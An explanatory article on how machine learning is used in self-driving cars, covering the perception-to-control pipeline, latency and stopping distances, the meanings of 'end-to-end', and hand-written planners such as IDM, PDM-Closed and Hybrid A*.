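# Machine learning in self-driving cars: from recognising objects to driving the car

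## The parts of a self-driving system

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the driving. Sensors measure the surroundings, software turns the measurements into a path and a speed, and actuators work the steering, accelerator and brakes. Engineers have usually split the software into a chain of modules. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go in the next few seconds. Planning chooses the car's own path and speed, and control makes the car follow them. Machine learning, which derives a program's behaviour from examples instead of rules written by engineers, can take over one module or all of them. How many it should take over is a central dispute in the design of these cars.

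Two open-source systems, Apollo and Autoware, show in detail what each part passes to the next. Apollo is the driving platform of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Autoware began at the Japanese company TIER IV, and the Autoware Foundation now maintains it. Because the code of both is public, outside researchers have been able to measure how long each part takes to run.

### Sensors and maps

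A camera records colour and texture, so it is the sensor that picks up traffic lights, signs and painted lines. It depends on light from outside the car, and glare or darkness degrades its images. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a cloud of points, each with a measured distance, by day or night. Radar uses radio waves and gives a coarser picture, but it measures an object's speed as well as its distance, and it keeps working in bad weather. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* traces the practice of combining the three to the desert races that DARPA, the US defence research agency, held in 2004 and 2005. No car finished the first race. The winner of the second merged its laser, camera and radar readings into one model of the terrain, so that radar could still register metal objects when dust obscured the camera and the lidar.

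The sensors run at different rates. In version 3.0 of Apollo, a radar reading arrives every 10 milliseconds, a camera image every 33 and a lidar scan every 100. They also produce a lot of data. The full-size car in He and Shi's *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) had a lidar that returned 115,200 points per scan and seven cameras that each took at least 42 high-resolution images a second.

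Many systems add a high-definition (HD) map, which surveyors record before the car drives the route. According to Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, such a map holds the positions of traffic lights, the shape of the road, the way lanes connect and the rights of way. A separate component, localization, finds the car's position on the map, often by aligning the latest lidar scan with a stored one to within centimetres. Other components then use this position. Apollo, for example, combines it with the map to work out when and where in the camera image to search for a traffic light, because searching every image in full would take too much computing. Someone has to make the HD map and keep it current, so some developers instead use an ordinary navigation map, which covers far more roads but leaves the car to work out the lanes itself.

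### From perception to control

Perception takes in camera images, lidar points and radar readings and produces a list of objects. Each object has a three-dimensional box with a position, a heading and a speed, and a label such as "car" or "pedestrian". Perception also outputs the states of traffic lights. Neural networks now do most of the detection. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training adjusts those values until the outputs match the right answers in a collection of examples, the training data. For an object detector, the examples are sensor recordings on which people have marked the boxes.

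Because a single detection may be an error, the software usually adds an object to its list only after the detectors have found it in a set number of recent frames, where a frame is one image or scan (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023, *COLA*). At ten scans a second, the software drops any scan that takes more than 100 milliseconds to process. Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *ADPerf*, altered lidar scans so that the detectors in Apollo and Autoware found more objects. Average detection time rose by up to 11.5 milliseconds, the share of dropped scans rose by 9%, and the forecasts that depended on those scans deviated markedly.

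The prediction component takes the list of objects and forecasts a trajectory, a sequence of positions with times, for each moving object. In Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview*, one object can have several trajectories, each with a probability, so a pedestrian at the kerb might have one that stays on the pavement and one that crosses. The simplest forecast assumes that every object keeps its present speed and direction. Learned predictors also use the object's past movement and the layout of the road.

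Planning takes in these forecasts along with the route, the traffic lights, the map and the car's own position and speed. Its output is another trajectory, this time for the car itself, with a speed and an acceleration at each point. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner*, set the length at eight seconds or 200 metres as a minimum. Theirs is a hand-written planner, which means that engineers specified how it chooses. It gives every candidate path a cost:

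total cost = smoothness cost + obstacle cost + lane cost

The smoothness cost penalises sharp bends, and the lane cost penalises distance from the centre of the lane. The obstacle cost is zero when an obstacle is far away, grows as the gap narrows, and jumps to a very large value inside a safety buffer. The planner picks the path with the lowest total cost, smooths it, and works out a speed for each point along it in a similar way.

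Control turns the trajectory into commands. In Autoware's *Control component design*, these are a steering angle and its rate of change, plus a target speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). An adapter converts them into pedal positions for the specific vehicle. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes two feedback loops. In the inner loop, the controller receives data on the car's motion and corrects the commands to keep the car on the planned trajectory. In the outer loop, the car's position and speed go back to perception, and the whole chain runs again.

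A self-driving system can issue plans at intervals shorter than the time it takes to produce each one, because its components work in parallel, each on a different frame, like stations on an assembly line. It can issue a new plan every tenth of a second, for example, even though each plan is based on measurements that are half a second old.

### A pedestrian 30 metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 13.4 metres per second, which is 30 miles or 48 kilometres per hour, when a pedestrian steps into its lane 30 metres ahead. The car covers ground at full speed until the brakes act, and then slows. With speed *v*, delay *t* and braking deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

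*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

Hard braking on a dry road slows a car at about 7 metres per second squared, so the second term, the braking distance, is 12.8 metres whatever the software does. That leaves 17.2 metres for the delay, which the car covers in about 1.28 seconds. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car stops in 19.5 metres. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, it needs 32.9 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 23 kilometres per hour.

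Both figures are realistic. He and Shi timed Autoware on their car from the arrival of sensor data to the driving decision. The average was 0.52 seconds, but one run in a hundred took longer than 1.04 seconds, and the slowest took 1.42. DriveVA, a large learned driving model, is at the slow end of the range. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that its median delay from input to plan was 1.50 seconds on a real car. The model's computation alone met the study's 1.2-second deadline, but getting data in and plans out pushed the total over it.

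| Delay | Example | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Pedestrian at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 s | Autoware, average (He and Shi) | 7.0 m | 19.8 m | Car stops 10 m short |
| 1.04 s | Autoware, slowest 1% (He and Shi) | 13.9 m | 26.7 m | Car stops 3 m short |
| 1.42 s | Autoware, slowest run (He and Shi) | 19.0 m | 31.8 m | Hit at about 18 km/h |
| 1.50 s | DriveVA, median (*Triage Before Fine-Tuning*) | 20.1 m | 32.9 m | Hit at about 23 km/h |

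The Autoware figures exclude the time the sensors take to capture a frame and the brakes take to respond, so the true margins are smaller. People are no quicker on average. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) puts drivers' typical reaction times at 0.6 to 0.7 seconds, and Liu and colleagues give 0.7 to 1.5 seconds.

Delays at any stage can use up the 1.28 seconds. The pedestrian may step out just after a lidar scan and go unscanned for up to 0.1 seconds, until the next one. If perception requires three detections before it lists a new object, two more scans add another 0.2 seconds. Perception was the slowest component on He and Shi's car, averaging 0.28 seconds against 0.12 for planning. Prediction may need several frames before its forecast changes from "standing at the kerb" to "crossing", and until then the planner has no reason to brake, even though its list of objects is correct. Planning also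 takes longer in traffic. Liu and colleagues found that in Apollo it took up to 1.8 times as long when many nearby objects mattered to safety. Finally, the brakes take time to respond to the command.

Passing messages between programs took 0.37 of the 0.52 seconds of delay on He and Shi's car, and they estimated that a faster way of sharing memory would cut the total to 0.29 seconds. Liu and colleagues found the same overhead negligible in Apollo, so it seems to come from one implementation rather than from modular design. They also simulated harder cases, delaying the driving command a little longer each time until the car crashed. When another vehicle cut in from a hidden position 3.9 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 kilometres per hour, the longest delay that avoided a crash was 0.16 seconds. Every delay in the table above is much longer. In such cases the car has to slow down before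 anything appears, which depends more on prediction and planning than on computing speed.

### Who is responsible for the driving

The consequences of late braking depend on whether a person is there to step in. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from a professional body of vehicle engineers, provides the usual vocabulary. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation under all conditions). Levels 2 and 4 cover most of the systems now in dispute. Level 2 is officially "partial driving automation", though people often call it driver assistance, which is SAE's name for Level 1. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person at the wheel is still the driver and "must constantly supervise", according to SAE's (2022) chart. At Level 4, officially "high driving automation" and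 more plainly driverless operation, the system needs no human driver within its operating conditions, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather for which it has approval. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over on request.

Levels apply to the feature in use, so one car can offer features at several levels. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only for a moment. Levels also do not measure how well a system drives. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a growing class of products, informally called "L2++", that can handle nearly all of a city trip while the driver watches. These remain Level 2. If such a car brakes 1.5 seconds late, the driver is supposed to have braked already, whereas a Level 4 system has to catch its own mistake.

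### Testing a plan

Engineers test planners in two ways. In open-loop testing, they feed the software a recording of a real drive and compare its plan, which is never carried out, with what the human driver did next. In closed-loop testing, the plan moves the car, usually in a simulator, and the next sensor readings or object positions depend on that movement. In the pedestrian case, a plan that brakes half a second late may differ from the recording by only a few metres, so it gets a small error in an open-loop test, while a closed-loop test continues until the collision. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) used both methods at the self-driving company Motional. The researchers let planners drive through 30-second scenes from the company's Las Vegas recordings and counted collisions. They also replayed road tests in open loop to see what a different configuration would have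 planned at the same instant.

### How learning spread along the chain

The first learned driving system, ALVINN, covered nearly the whole chain. It was a small neural network that took a coarse camera image and laser range readings and produced a steering direction. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) dates it to 1989. It could only follow a road. For the next two decades the strongest systems relied on engineered software. In 1995 a team under the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns made a 1,600-kilometre road journey in a car that steered itself for 95% of the way. Its algorithms concentrated scarce computing power on selected parts of the image.

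Machine learning returned to self-driving cars through perception. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in recognising the contents of photographs, and within a few years networks could find cars and pedestrians in camera images with high accuracy. Prediction was a natural next step because recordings of traffic already show what each road user did next, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Planning came after that. Planners can also learn from recordings of human drivers, but this is harder because a planner's mistakes change what happens next. By 2024 Tesla had replaced its hand-written driving code with a network, and other companies have moved in the same direction to different extents.

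Machine learning is still used unevenly across the parts of a self-driving system. In its default set-up, Autoware 2.0.0 uses neural networks to detect objects in lidar data, but its planner is hand-written. The release includes a learned planner as an option. Networks that turn sensor data directly into a trajectory are available in separate packages, which the default set-up does not start.

Modules developed separately may not work well together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that engineers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good driving, and that prediction may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. For example, a detector can earn the same credit for a pedestrian behind a fence as for one in the car's path. Training the components together, one of several meanings of "end-to-end", is a response to this mismatch.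 But the interfaces between modules also let an engineer check the log after a collision to see whether the system missed the pedestrian, forecast their movement wrongly, or forecast it correctly but kept the car's speed unchanged. Designers therefore have to decide how far to extend learning from perception towards planning, and how much readable structure and hand-written checking to keep around it.

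## What "end-to-end" means

People who work on self-driving cars use "end-to-end" with at least four meanings, one of which is that the components are trained jointly. The ends are usually the sensor data and the driving output, but writers disagree about what may lie between them and sometimes about where the ends are. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* calls the term "overloaded". Nebot and Berrio Perez use it in two ways in one article. They write that one neural network replaced Tesla's whole driving stack, but their diagram of the end-to-end approach shows separate perception, prediction and planning modules that learn jointly.

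### One network from sensors to steering

In its oldest and narrowest sense, "end-to-end" means single-network driving, in which one neural network takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory or controls without having to produce a human-readable description at any step. The standard early example is ALVINN, a road-follower from 1989. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a network whose inputs were a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and an 8-by-32 range image. These fed 29 internal units, which fed 45 output units, each representing one curvature between sharp left and sharp right. The vehicle followed the curvature with the highest output.

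Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-drawn road images, because collecting enough real ones would have been difficult. ALVINN then steered a van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood. Conventional vision software had driven the same course twice as fast on a faster computer, but it had taken many months to develop, while ALVINN had trained for half an hour. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned to steer in under five minutes by imitating a human driver. ALVINN had two weaknesses that still matter. When Pomerleau replaced the range image with a constant, obstacle-free one, the driving did not noticeably change, so the network was making little use of its range sensor. At a fork, it could output two very different directions at once and swing between them.

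DAVE-2, from the chipmaker Nvidia, applied the same idea with far more data. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with about 250,000 adjustable values that turns the image from one front camera into a steering command. Training reduced the squared difference between the network's command and the human driver's. This is imitation learning, in which a model is trained to reproduce recorded human driving. Recordings of good driving rarely show how to recover from a drift, so the team added images from two side cameras and artificially shifted views, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back on course within two seconds.

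The data came to about 72 hours of driving. The network's internal signals traced the edges of the road, although nobody had labelled them. Bojarski and colleagues note that the parts of such a network that recognise the road cannot be cleanly separated from the parts that steer. The network did not control speed, but on a typical drive in New Jersey it steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulations, that is one takeover every five minutes.

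Since then, the usual output has become a trajectory covering several seconds. The network also receives a route instruction such as "turn left", which removes the ambiguity ALVINN faced at forks. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, large fleets now supply millions of hours of training data. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) reports that the early single networks struggled with rare situations and unfamiliar places, and that they were followed by structured "modular end-to-end" systems and then by models built on language and image generators. Some recent planners again do without structure. *GGDriver* (2026) distinguishes planners trained partly on labelled objects and lanes from "perception-free" planners, such as its own, trained without those labels.

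Most of these systems now output a planned path rather than steering commands. *Beyond Planning* (2026) points out that a conventional controller usually carries out the plan, and that such controllers expect a smooth path, whereas a learned planner's output can jump from one moment to the next. Training compares the planned path with the recorded one, so it doesn't account for how the car actually moves. The paper proposes including a mathematical model of the vehicle in training, so that the network also learns from errors in the car's motion.

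### Components that learn together

In the second sense, the system has separate components that are trained together end to end. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a good example, UniAD, which has modules for tracking objects, mapping lanes, forecasting motion, forecasting which areas other road users will occupy, and planning. The modules pass each other "queries", lists of numbers that each represent one object or one piece of road. Training determines what the numbers mean, though the system can also convert them into boxes and lanes for people to look at.

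Suppose that perception turns sensor data into a description *h*, and the planner turns *h* into a trajectory *τ*. Training measures the error *L* between *τ* and the path a human drove. The correction for any adjustable value *w* inside perception then depends on three factors:

∂*L*/∂*w* = ∂*L*/∂*τ* × ∂*τ*/∂*h* × ∂*h*/∂*w*

The last factor is how much *w* changes the description, the middle one is how much the description changes the plan, and the first is how much the plan changes the error. A mistake about a pedestrian behind a fence barely changes the plan, so the middle factor is close to zero and perception receives almost no correction from the driving error. The same mistake about a pedestrian in the lane produces a large correction. If engineers train perception on its own, or if the planner is a set of yes-or-no rules that do not vary smoothly with *h*, perception receives no useful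 correction from the driving error.

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Dragomir Anguelov, who leads research at the robotaxi company Waymo, argues that "end-to-end" refers to a training strategy, not an architecture. "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," Anguelov said, adding that the field had not agreed on whether there should be only one component. DAVE-2 and UniAD are both end-to-end by his definition, but UniAD is not by the definition in Kapse, where a single learned module replaces the others.

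Training all the parts of a driving system at once can work badly. UniAD's developers trained its perception modules alone for six passes through the data, then all the modules together for twenty, which they found more stable. *DiffE2E* (2025) describes a driving model that scored 82.9 when its perception and planning were trained in two stages but 18.2 when they were trained in one, mainly because the one-stage version could not keep to its lane. So a system called "end-to-end" may owe much of its performance to training its parts separately.

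### A learned planner or learned perception alone

Some writers also call a learned planner "end-to-end" when it reads the output of a separate perception system. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* includes two such planners in its history of end-to-end driving. ChauffeurNet, a Waymo planner from 2018, took in a top-down drawing of the scene produced by other software, and PlanT plans from a list of objects. *EMPERROR* (2024) classes a detector followed by a planner as modular. In this arrangement, the planner receives only the detector's list of objects. If the detector places a cyclist a metre too far to the left, the planner has no camera image to correct the error.

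Others apply the phrase to perception alone. Chen, Xu and Tomizuka (2020), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving Perception with Sequential Latent Representation Learning*, trained one model to do detection, tracking, localization and mapping together. The model turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, and a separate system decides how to drive. Similarly, researchers who build detectors and trackers call a network end-to-end when it has no hand-written step for discarding duplicate boxes or linking detections from one frame to the next.

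### Two questions in one phrase

These uses of "end-to-end" mix how much of the chain from sensors to steering is learned with how many readable interfaces remain along it. The table shows the first by row and the second by column.

| Learned part of the chain | Planner receives only a readable description | Readable description exists, but planner also receives learned features | No readable description required |
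|---|---|---|---|
| Perception only | Autoware's default set-up | Not workable | Not workable |
| Perception and planning | Detector followed by a learned planner (*EMPERROR*) | UniAD (Hu and colleagues) | *GGDriver* |
| Everything up to the steering command | Possible in principle | Possible in principle | ALVINN (Pomerleau), DAVE-2 (Bojarski and colleagues) |

Two cells of the table are unworkable because a hand-written planner needs the quantities that its rules mention, such as the distance to a pedestrian. It cannot use learned features, which are numbers whose meaning no engineer has defined. A learned planner can use either, so a fully learned system can have many readable interfaces or none. The table leaves out whether engineers trained the parts together, which is the subject of Anguelov's point. A detector and a learned planner can sit in the same cell whether they were trained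 separately or together, because corrections can pass through the readable values between them as long as those values vary smoothly.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, makes a different distinction. In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), who run the company, contrast monolithic systems with compound ones. In a monolithic system, one network does the whole job. A compound system joins several subsystems with "glue code", and people define each subsystem's role, its interfaces and how it is developed. Their example of a compound system is ChatGPT, which multiplies two large numbers by writing a short program, running it and putting the result into a sentence. Every subsystem of a compound driving system could be a neural network, so the distinction is not a measure of how much is learned.

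"Monolithic" describes the software in the car and is not a measure of how much engineering went into producing it. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that monolithic systems still use hand-written code, in the software that prepares the training data. Tesla, for instance, had to remove recordings of drivers who rolled through stop signs, or its network would have learned to do the same.

### Hard cases

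A single network may also output a list of objects. One example is *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Waymo built on Gemini, Google's model for text and images. EMMA takes camera images and a text prompt, and depending on the prompt it writes out a trajectory, the layout of the lanes or a list of objects. The list and the trajectory are answers to different prompts, so nothing forces them to agree. In the terms of the table, EMMA has a readable output but not a readable interface. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz count a network with both outputs as technically end-to-end, and they argue that the list helps in training. A tractor appears at the roadside far more often than directly ahead, so a network that must list every vehicle learns to recognise tractors from much less data. Training on the list affects the network even if the planner never uses the list on the road.

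EMMA can also write down the important objects and a reason for its decision before it gives the trajectory, which looks more like an interface. Hwang and colleagues found that writing these before or after the trajectory made no significant difference to quality, and suggested producing the trajectory first when time is short. In later work on similar models, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that training a model without written reasoning changed its planning scores only slightly. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) argues that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether one particular model's plan depends on what it wrote. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) avoids that problem by inserting contradictory reasons, such as ones for emergency braking and for fast acceleration, into the reasoning for the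 same scene. The trajectories were nearly identical as long as the model had either the camera images or the car's recent motion.

The same test, changing the description to see whether the plan changes, applies to jointly trained modules whose planner can plan without the object list. UniAD's planner uses a learned overhead view of the scene and the results of the earlier modules. Hu and colleagues show a case in which tracking misses objects and the plan is still reasonable. That is useful on the road, but when an object is missing from the list, an engineer cannot infer that the planner had no information about it.

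Planning can also depend only weakly on perception. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested VAD, another jointly trained system. With simulated rain on the cameras, its mapping score fell from 47.0 to 13.0, while the average error of its plans rose only from 0.37 to 0.45 metres. Blank images disabled perception completely but left the plans largely intact, because VAD was relying on the car's own speed. These were open-loop tests on recordings in which the car drove straight ahead 73.9% of the time, so they may understate how much the planner would use its cameras in harder traffic.

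In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) take a finer measurement by removing one perceived object at a time from a trained planner's internal list and recording how far the plan moves. In a planner called SparseDrive, removing objects that could physically affect the car moved the plan 9.5 times as much as removing objects that could not. In individual frames, however, removing an irrelevant object sometimes moved the plan as much as removing a relevant one. The list therefore influences this planner, but an engineer cannot tell from reading it which entry caused the car to brake.

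Another awkward case is a single network whose output passes through a rule-based filter. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a model trained end-to-end, followed by a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories. The network is end-to-end in Anguelov's sense, and the car as a whole is a compound system in Mobileye's. UniAD, which researchers routinely call end-to-end, has a hand-written step of its own. After the network proposes a path, an optimiser looks for a nearby path with a lower cost:

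cost = distance from the proposed path + closeness to areas that others are forecast to occupy

Engineers set the weight of each term. The step runs only when the system is driving, so the network isn't trained to account for it. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the step cut the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%, so some of the measured safety of this well-known end-to-end planner comes from a formula. The step also moved the plan slightly further from the human driver's path, from 1.76 to 1.81 metres.

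The last case is a learned planner that only ranks candidate trajectories from a hand-written list. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) counts such planners as end-to-end, and *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes systems in which a network learns to score paths supplied by an ordinary algorithm. The label fits the training, because errors in the ranking can be used to adjust every learned part, back to the one that processes the camera images. But the network can only choose a trajectory that is on the list. In the earlier example of the pedestrian 30 metres ahead, with Autoware's average delay, the car would need about 37 metres to stop if no candidate braked harder than 3 metres per second squared. Even with a perfect ranking, it would hit the pedestrian at about 23 kilometres per hour unless it could steer around them.

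## Machine learning confined to perception

Engineers can also have the car choose its trajectory without machine learning. In this design, neural networks find and label the objects around the car, and ordinary code tracks them, forecasts their movement and selects a path and a speed. Autoware's default set-up works this way. Much of the code applies a few formulas that a reader can check with a calculator.

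### Building the list of objects

For each frame, a detector outputs many candidate boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for every class in its training data, such as "car" or "cyclist". Hand-written code drops boxes that score below a threshold and removes duplicates. Each remaining object becomes a short entry in a list. In the Waymo research dataset that *MoST* (Mu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes, an object's box, velocity and label take up about ten values, instead of hundreds or thousands of pixels and laser points.

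The label the detector gives an object matters because later rules depend on it. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) presents a hand-written planner called PDM-Closed. According to the paper's supplementary material, the planner considers only the nearest 50 vehicles, 25 pedestrians, 10 bicycles and 50 static objects, so that a crowd does not use up its computing time. A candidate trajectory that hits a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle scores zero, while one that hits a traffic cone keeps half its score. If the detector labels a crouching person as a static object, the planner therefore penalises hitting them much less.

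Tracking links the boxes from one frame to the next. A common method is the Kalman filter, which predicts where each known object should be now, matches the prediction to a new detection, and blends the two:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction), with *K* = *p* / (*p* + *r*)

Here *p* and *r* are the uncertainties of the prediction and the measurement, expressed as variances. Suppose a cyclist is 20 metres ahead and pulling away at 2 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, the filter predicts 20.2 metres and the detector measures 20.5. With *p* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.04, *K* is 0.2 and the new estimate is 20.26 metres, so one noisy measurement moves the track only slightly. The filter corrects the speed in the same way, so it has no reliable speed estimate for a newly detected object until several frames have passed. Software that starts a new track whenever the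 label changes discards that history, as happened before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### Forecasting with a rule

PDM-Closed uses the simplest forecast, that every moving object will keep its current velocity for the next eight seconds. This forecast takes only about one of the planner's 91 milliseconds.

The rule works well for about a second and then becomes less accurate. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second starts braking at 3 metres per second squared, the forecast position is 1.5 metres too far ahead after one second and 6 metres after two. Frequent replanning limits the error, because each new forecast starts from the latest measured speed. It does not help with a pedestrian standing at the kerb, because the rule predicts no movement until tracking detects the first step.

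### Choosing a path and a speed

On an ordinary road, the planner can take its path from the map. PDM-Closed treats the lanes as a network, finds the shortest sequence of lanes along the route, and uses their centreline as the path. Without an HD map, the car has to construct the path itself. The planner in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) generates a fan of candidate curves ahead of the car. Among the curves that turn as the navigation command requires, it picks the one that stays longest on the area that perception has marked as drivable.

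The speed can come from a single formula, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, devised it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways, and planner designers later adopted it. It gives the car's acceleration from its own speed and the vehicle in front:

d*v*/d*t* = *a* (1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^*δ* − (*s*\*/*s*)²)

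*s*\* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

The car measures its speed *v*, the gap *s* to the vehicle in front, and the closing speed Δ*v*, its own speed minus that of the vehicle in front. Engineers set the rest: the desired speed *v*₀, the maximum acceleration *a*, the comfortable braking rate *b*, the gap at standstill *s*₀, the time gap *T* to keep, and an exponent *δ* that controls how early acceleration decreases as the car nears its desired speed.

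In the formula, the term (*v*/*v*₀)^*δ* is near zero at low speed and reaches 1 at the desired speed, where acceleration stops. The term (*s*\*/*s*)² compares the desired gap, *s*\*, with the actual gap, *s*. It has little effect when the actual gap is much longer than the desired one, but when the actual gap is shorter, it exceeds 1 and the car brakes. The desired gap grows with the closing speed, so the car starts slowing for a slower vehicle well before it gets close.

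Take a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a desired speed of 15, behind a car doing 5 metres per second 30 metres ahead. Let *a* = 1, *b* = 1.5, *δ* = 4, *s*₀ = 2 and *T* = 1.5. Then:

- *s*\* = 2 + 10 × 1.5 + (10 × 5) / (2√1.5) = 2 + 15 + 20.4 = 37.4 metres
- (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ = (10/15)⁴ = 0.20
- (*s*\*/*s*)² = (37.4/30)² = 1.56
- d*v*/d*t* = 1 × (1 − 0.20 − 1.56) ≈ −0.75 metres per second squared

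The car brakes gently. If the car in front holds its speed, the follower ends up at 5 metres per second with a gap of about 9.6 metres. The same settings give very different results for other traffic at the same distance:

| What is 30 m ahead | Closing speed | Desired gap *s*\* | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | +0.80 m/s² |
| Car at 10 m/s | 0 m/s | 17.0 m | +0.48 m/s² |
| Car at 5 m/s | 5 m/s | 37.4 m | −0.75 m/s² |
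| Red light or stopped car | 10 m/s | 57.8 m | −2.91 m/s² |

The last row covers red lights because PDM-Closed and the simpler IDM planner that Dauner and colleagues tested treat a junction with a red light as a stationary obstacle. The same formula therefore stops the car for both red lights and stationary obstacles.

Treiber and colleagues describe the model as collision-free because of how it brakes. A car approaching a standing obstacle needs a constant deceleration of *b*ₖ = *v*²/2*s* to stop in time, and at high closing speeds the formula brakes at about *b*ₖ²/*b*. With *b* = 1.5, a car that needs 1 metre per second squared brakes at only 0.67 and brakes harder later, while a car that needs 3 brakes at 6 until the situation is back under control. However, the formula does not limit braking to what the tyres can grip. With the settings of the worked example, if a stopped car appears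 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 13.4 metres per second, the formula gives braking of about 40 metres per second squared, but a dry road allows only about 7. The model also covers a single lane and does not include steering.

### Fifteen candidates instead of one

Dauner and colleagues found that no single desired speed suited every situation. A high one made IDM aggressive, and a low one left the car making too little progress. PDM-Closed therefore runs IDM many times with different settings and compares the results, in these steps:

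1. It generates 15 candidate trajectories, by combining five target speeds (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit) with three sideways positions (on the centreline, and one metre to either side). Each covers four seconds.
2. It simulates how the car would follow each candidate, using a steering and speed controller and a simple mathematical model of the car's motion. A real car does not follow a planned line exactly, and this step exposes the difference.
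3. It scores each simulated drive against the forecasts of the other road users.
4. It selects the candidate with the highest score and extends it to eight seconds.
5. If even that candidate leads to a collision within two seconds, it discards the plan and brakes as hard as it can.

The scoring combines requirements that can cancel a candidate with qualities that it trades off:

score = collision × road × direction × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

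The first three factors are 1 for a clean drive and fall to a half or zero if the car is at fault in a collision, leaves the road area, or drives against traffic. Progress ranges from 0 to 1, relative to the clean candidate that gets furthest. The time-to-collision value is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.95 seconds from a collision and 0 otherwise. Comfort is 1 if acceleration and similar quantities stay within limits.

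For example, a parked van may stick out slightly into the lane. The candidates on the centreline stop behind it. If they make 30% of the possible progress, they score at most (1.5 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.71. A candidate one metre to the left passes the van and scores 1. If an oncoming car would bring that candidate within 0.95 seconds of a collision, its score drops to (5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.58, and PDM-Closed keeps the car behind the van. This behaviour follows from the candidates and the weights, without a specific rule about parked vans.

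The planner is also set to accelerate harder than the plain IDM planner in the same tests. It raises *a* from 1 to 1.5 and *δ* from 4 to 10, so at 90% of its target speed the car accelerates at 0.98 metres per second squared instead of 0.34. PDM-Closed outscored the learned planners that Dauner and colleagues compared it with in simulation, but it cannot change lanes. When they tried to add lane changes, the car often collided while it was between two lanes.

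### Searching for a path, then improving it

If a lorry blocks the whole lane, or the car is in a car park, shifting the centreline by a metre is not enough, so planners search for a path. The classic method, A*, divides the ground into a grid, marks the blocked cells, and works outwards from the car. At each step it continues from the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. The resulting path is a chain of straight segments between cells, with corners that a car cannot follow.

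Hybrid A* fixes this by searching over headings as well as positions. It extends each position with short arcs that the car could steer, and stores the exact point each arc reaches instead of rounding it to the centre of a cell. *Practical Search Techniques in Path Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Dolgov, Thrun and colleagues, 2008) describes the method, which they developed for Stanford's entry in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars through a mock town. Their grid covered 160 by 160 metres in half-metre cells, with headings in steps of 5 degrees, giving more than seven million combinations of position and heading.

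A search that size needs good estimates of the remaining distance. Dolgov and colleagues calculated two and used the larger. The first accounts for the car's turning circle and ignores obstacles, and the second does the reverse. In one example, the search examined 21,515 positions using straight-line distance and 1,465 using the first estimate. The first estimate worked badly in a setting with dead ends, where the search examined 68,730 positions, but adding the second reduced that to 10,588. A complete replanning cycle took 50 to 300 milliseconds. The car used the method for parking and for U-turns on blocked roads.

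The resulting path is drivable but often contains needless swerves. *A Survey on Hybrid Motion Planning Methods for Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that a finer grid gives smoother results but increases computing time exponentially. A second stage, trajectory optimisation, needs less computation. It shifts the points of the path step by step to lower a penalty. In Dolgov and colleagues' version, the penalty has four parts: closeness to obstacles, collisions, bends tighter than the car can turn, and unevenness between neighbouring points.

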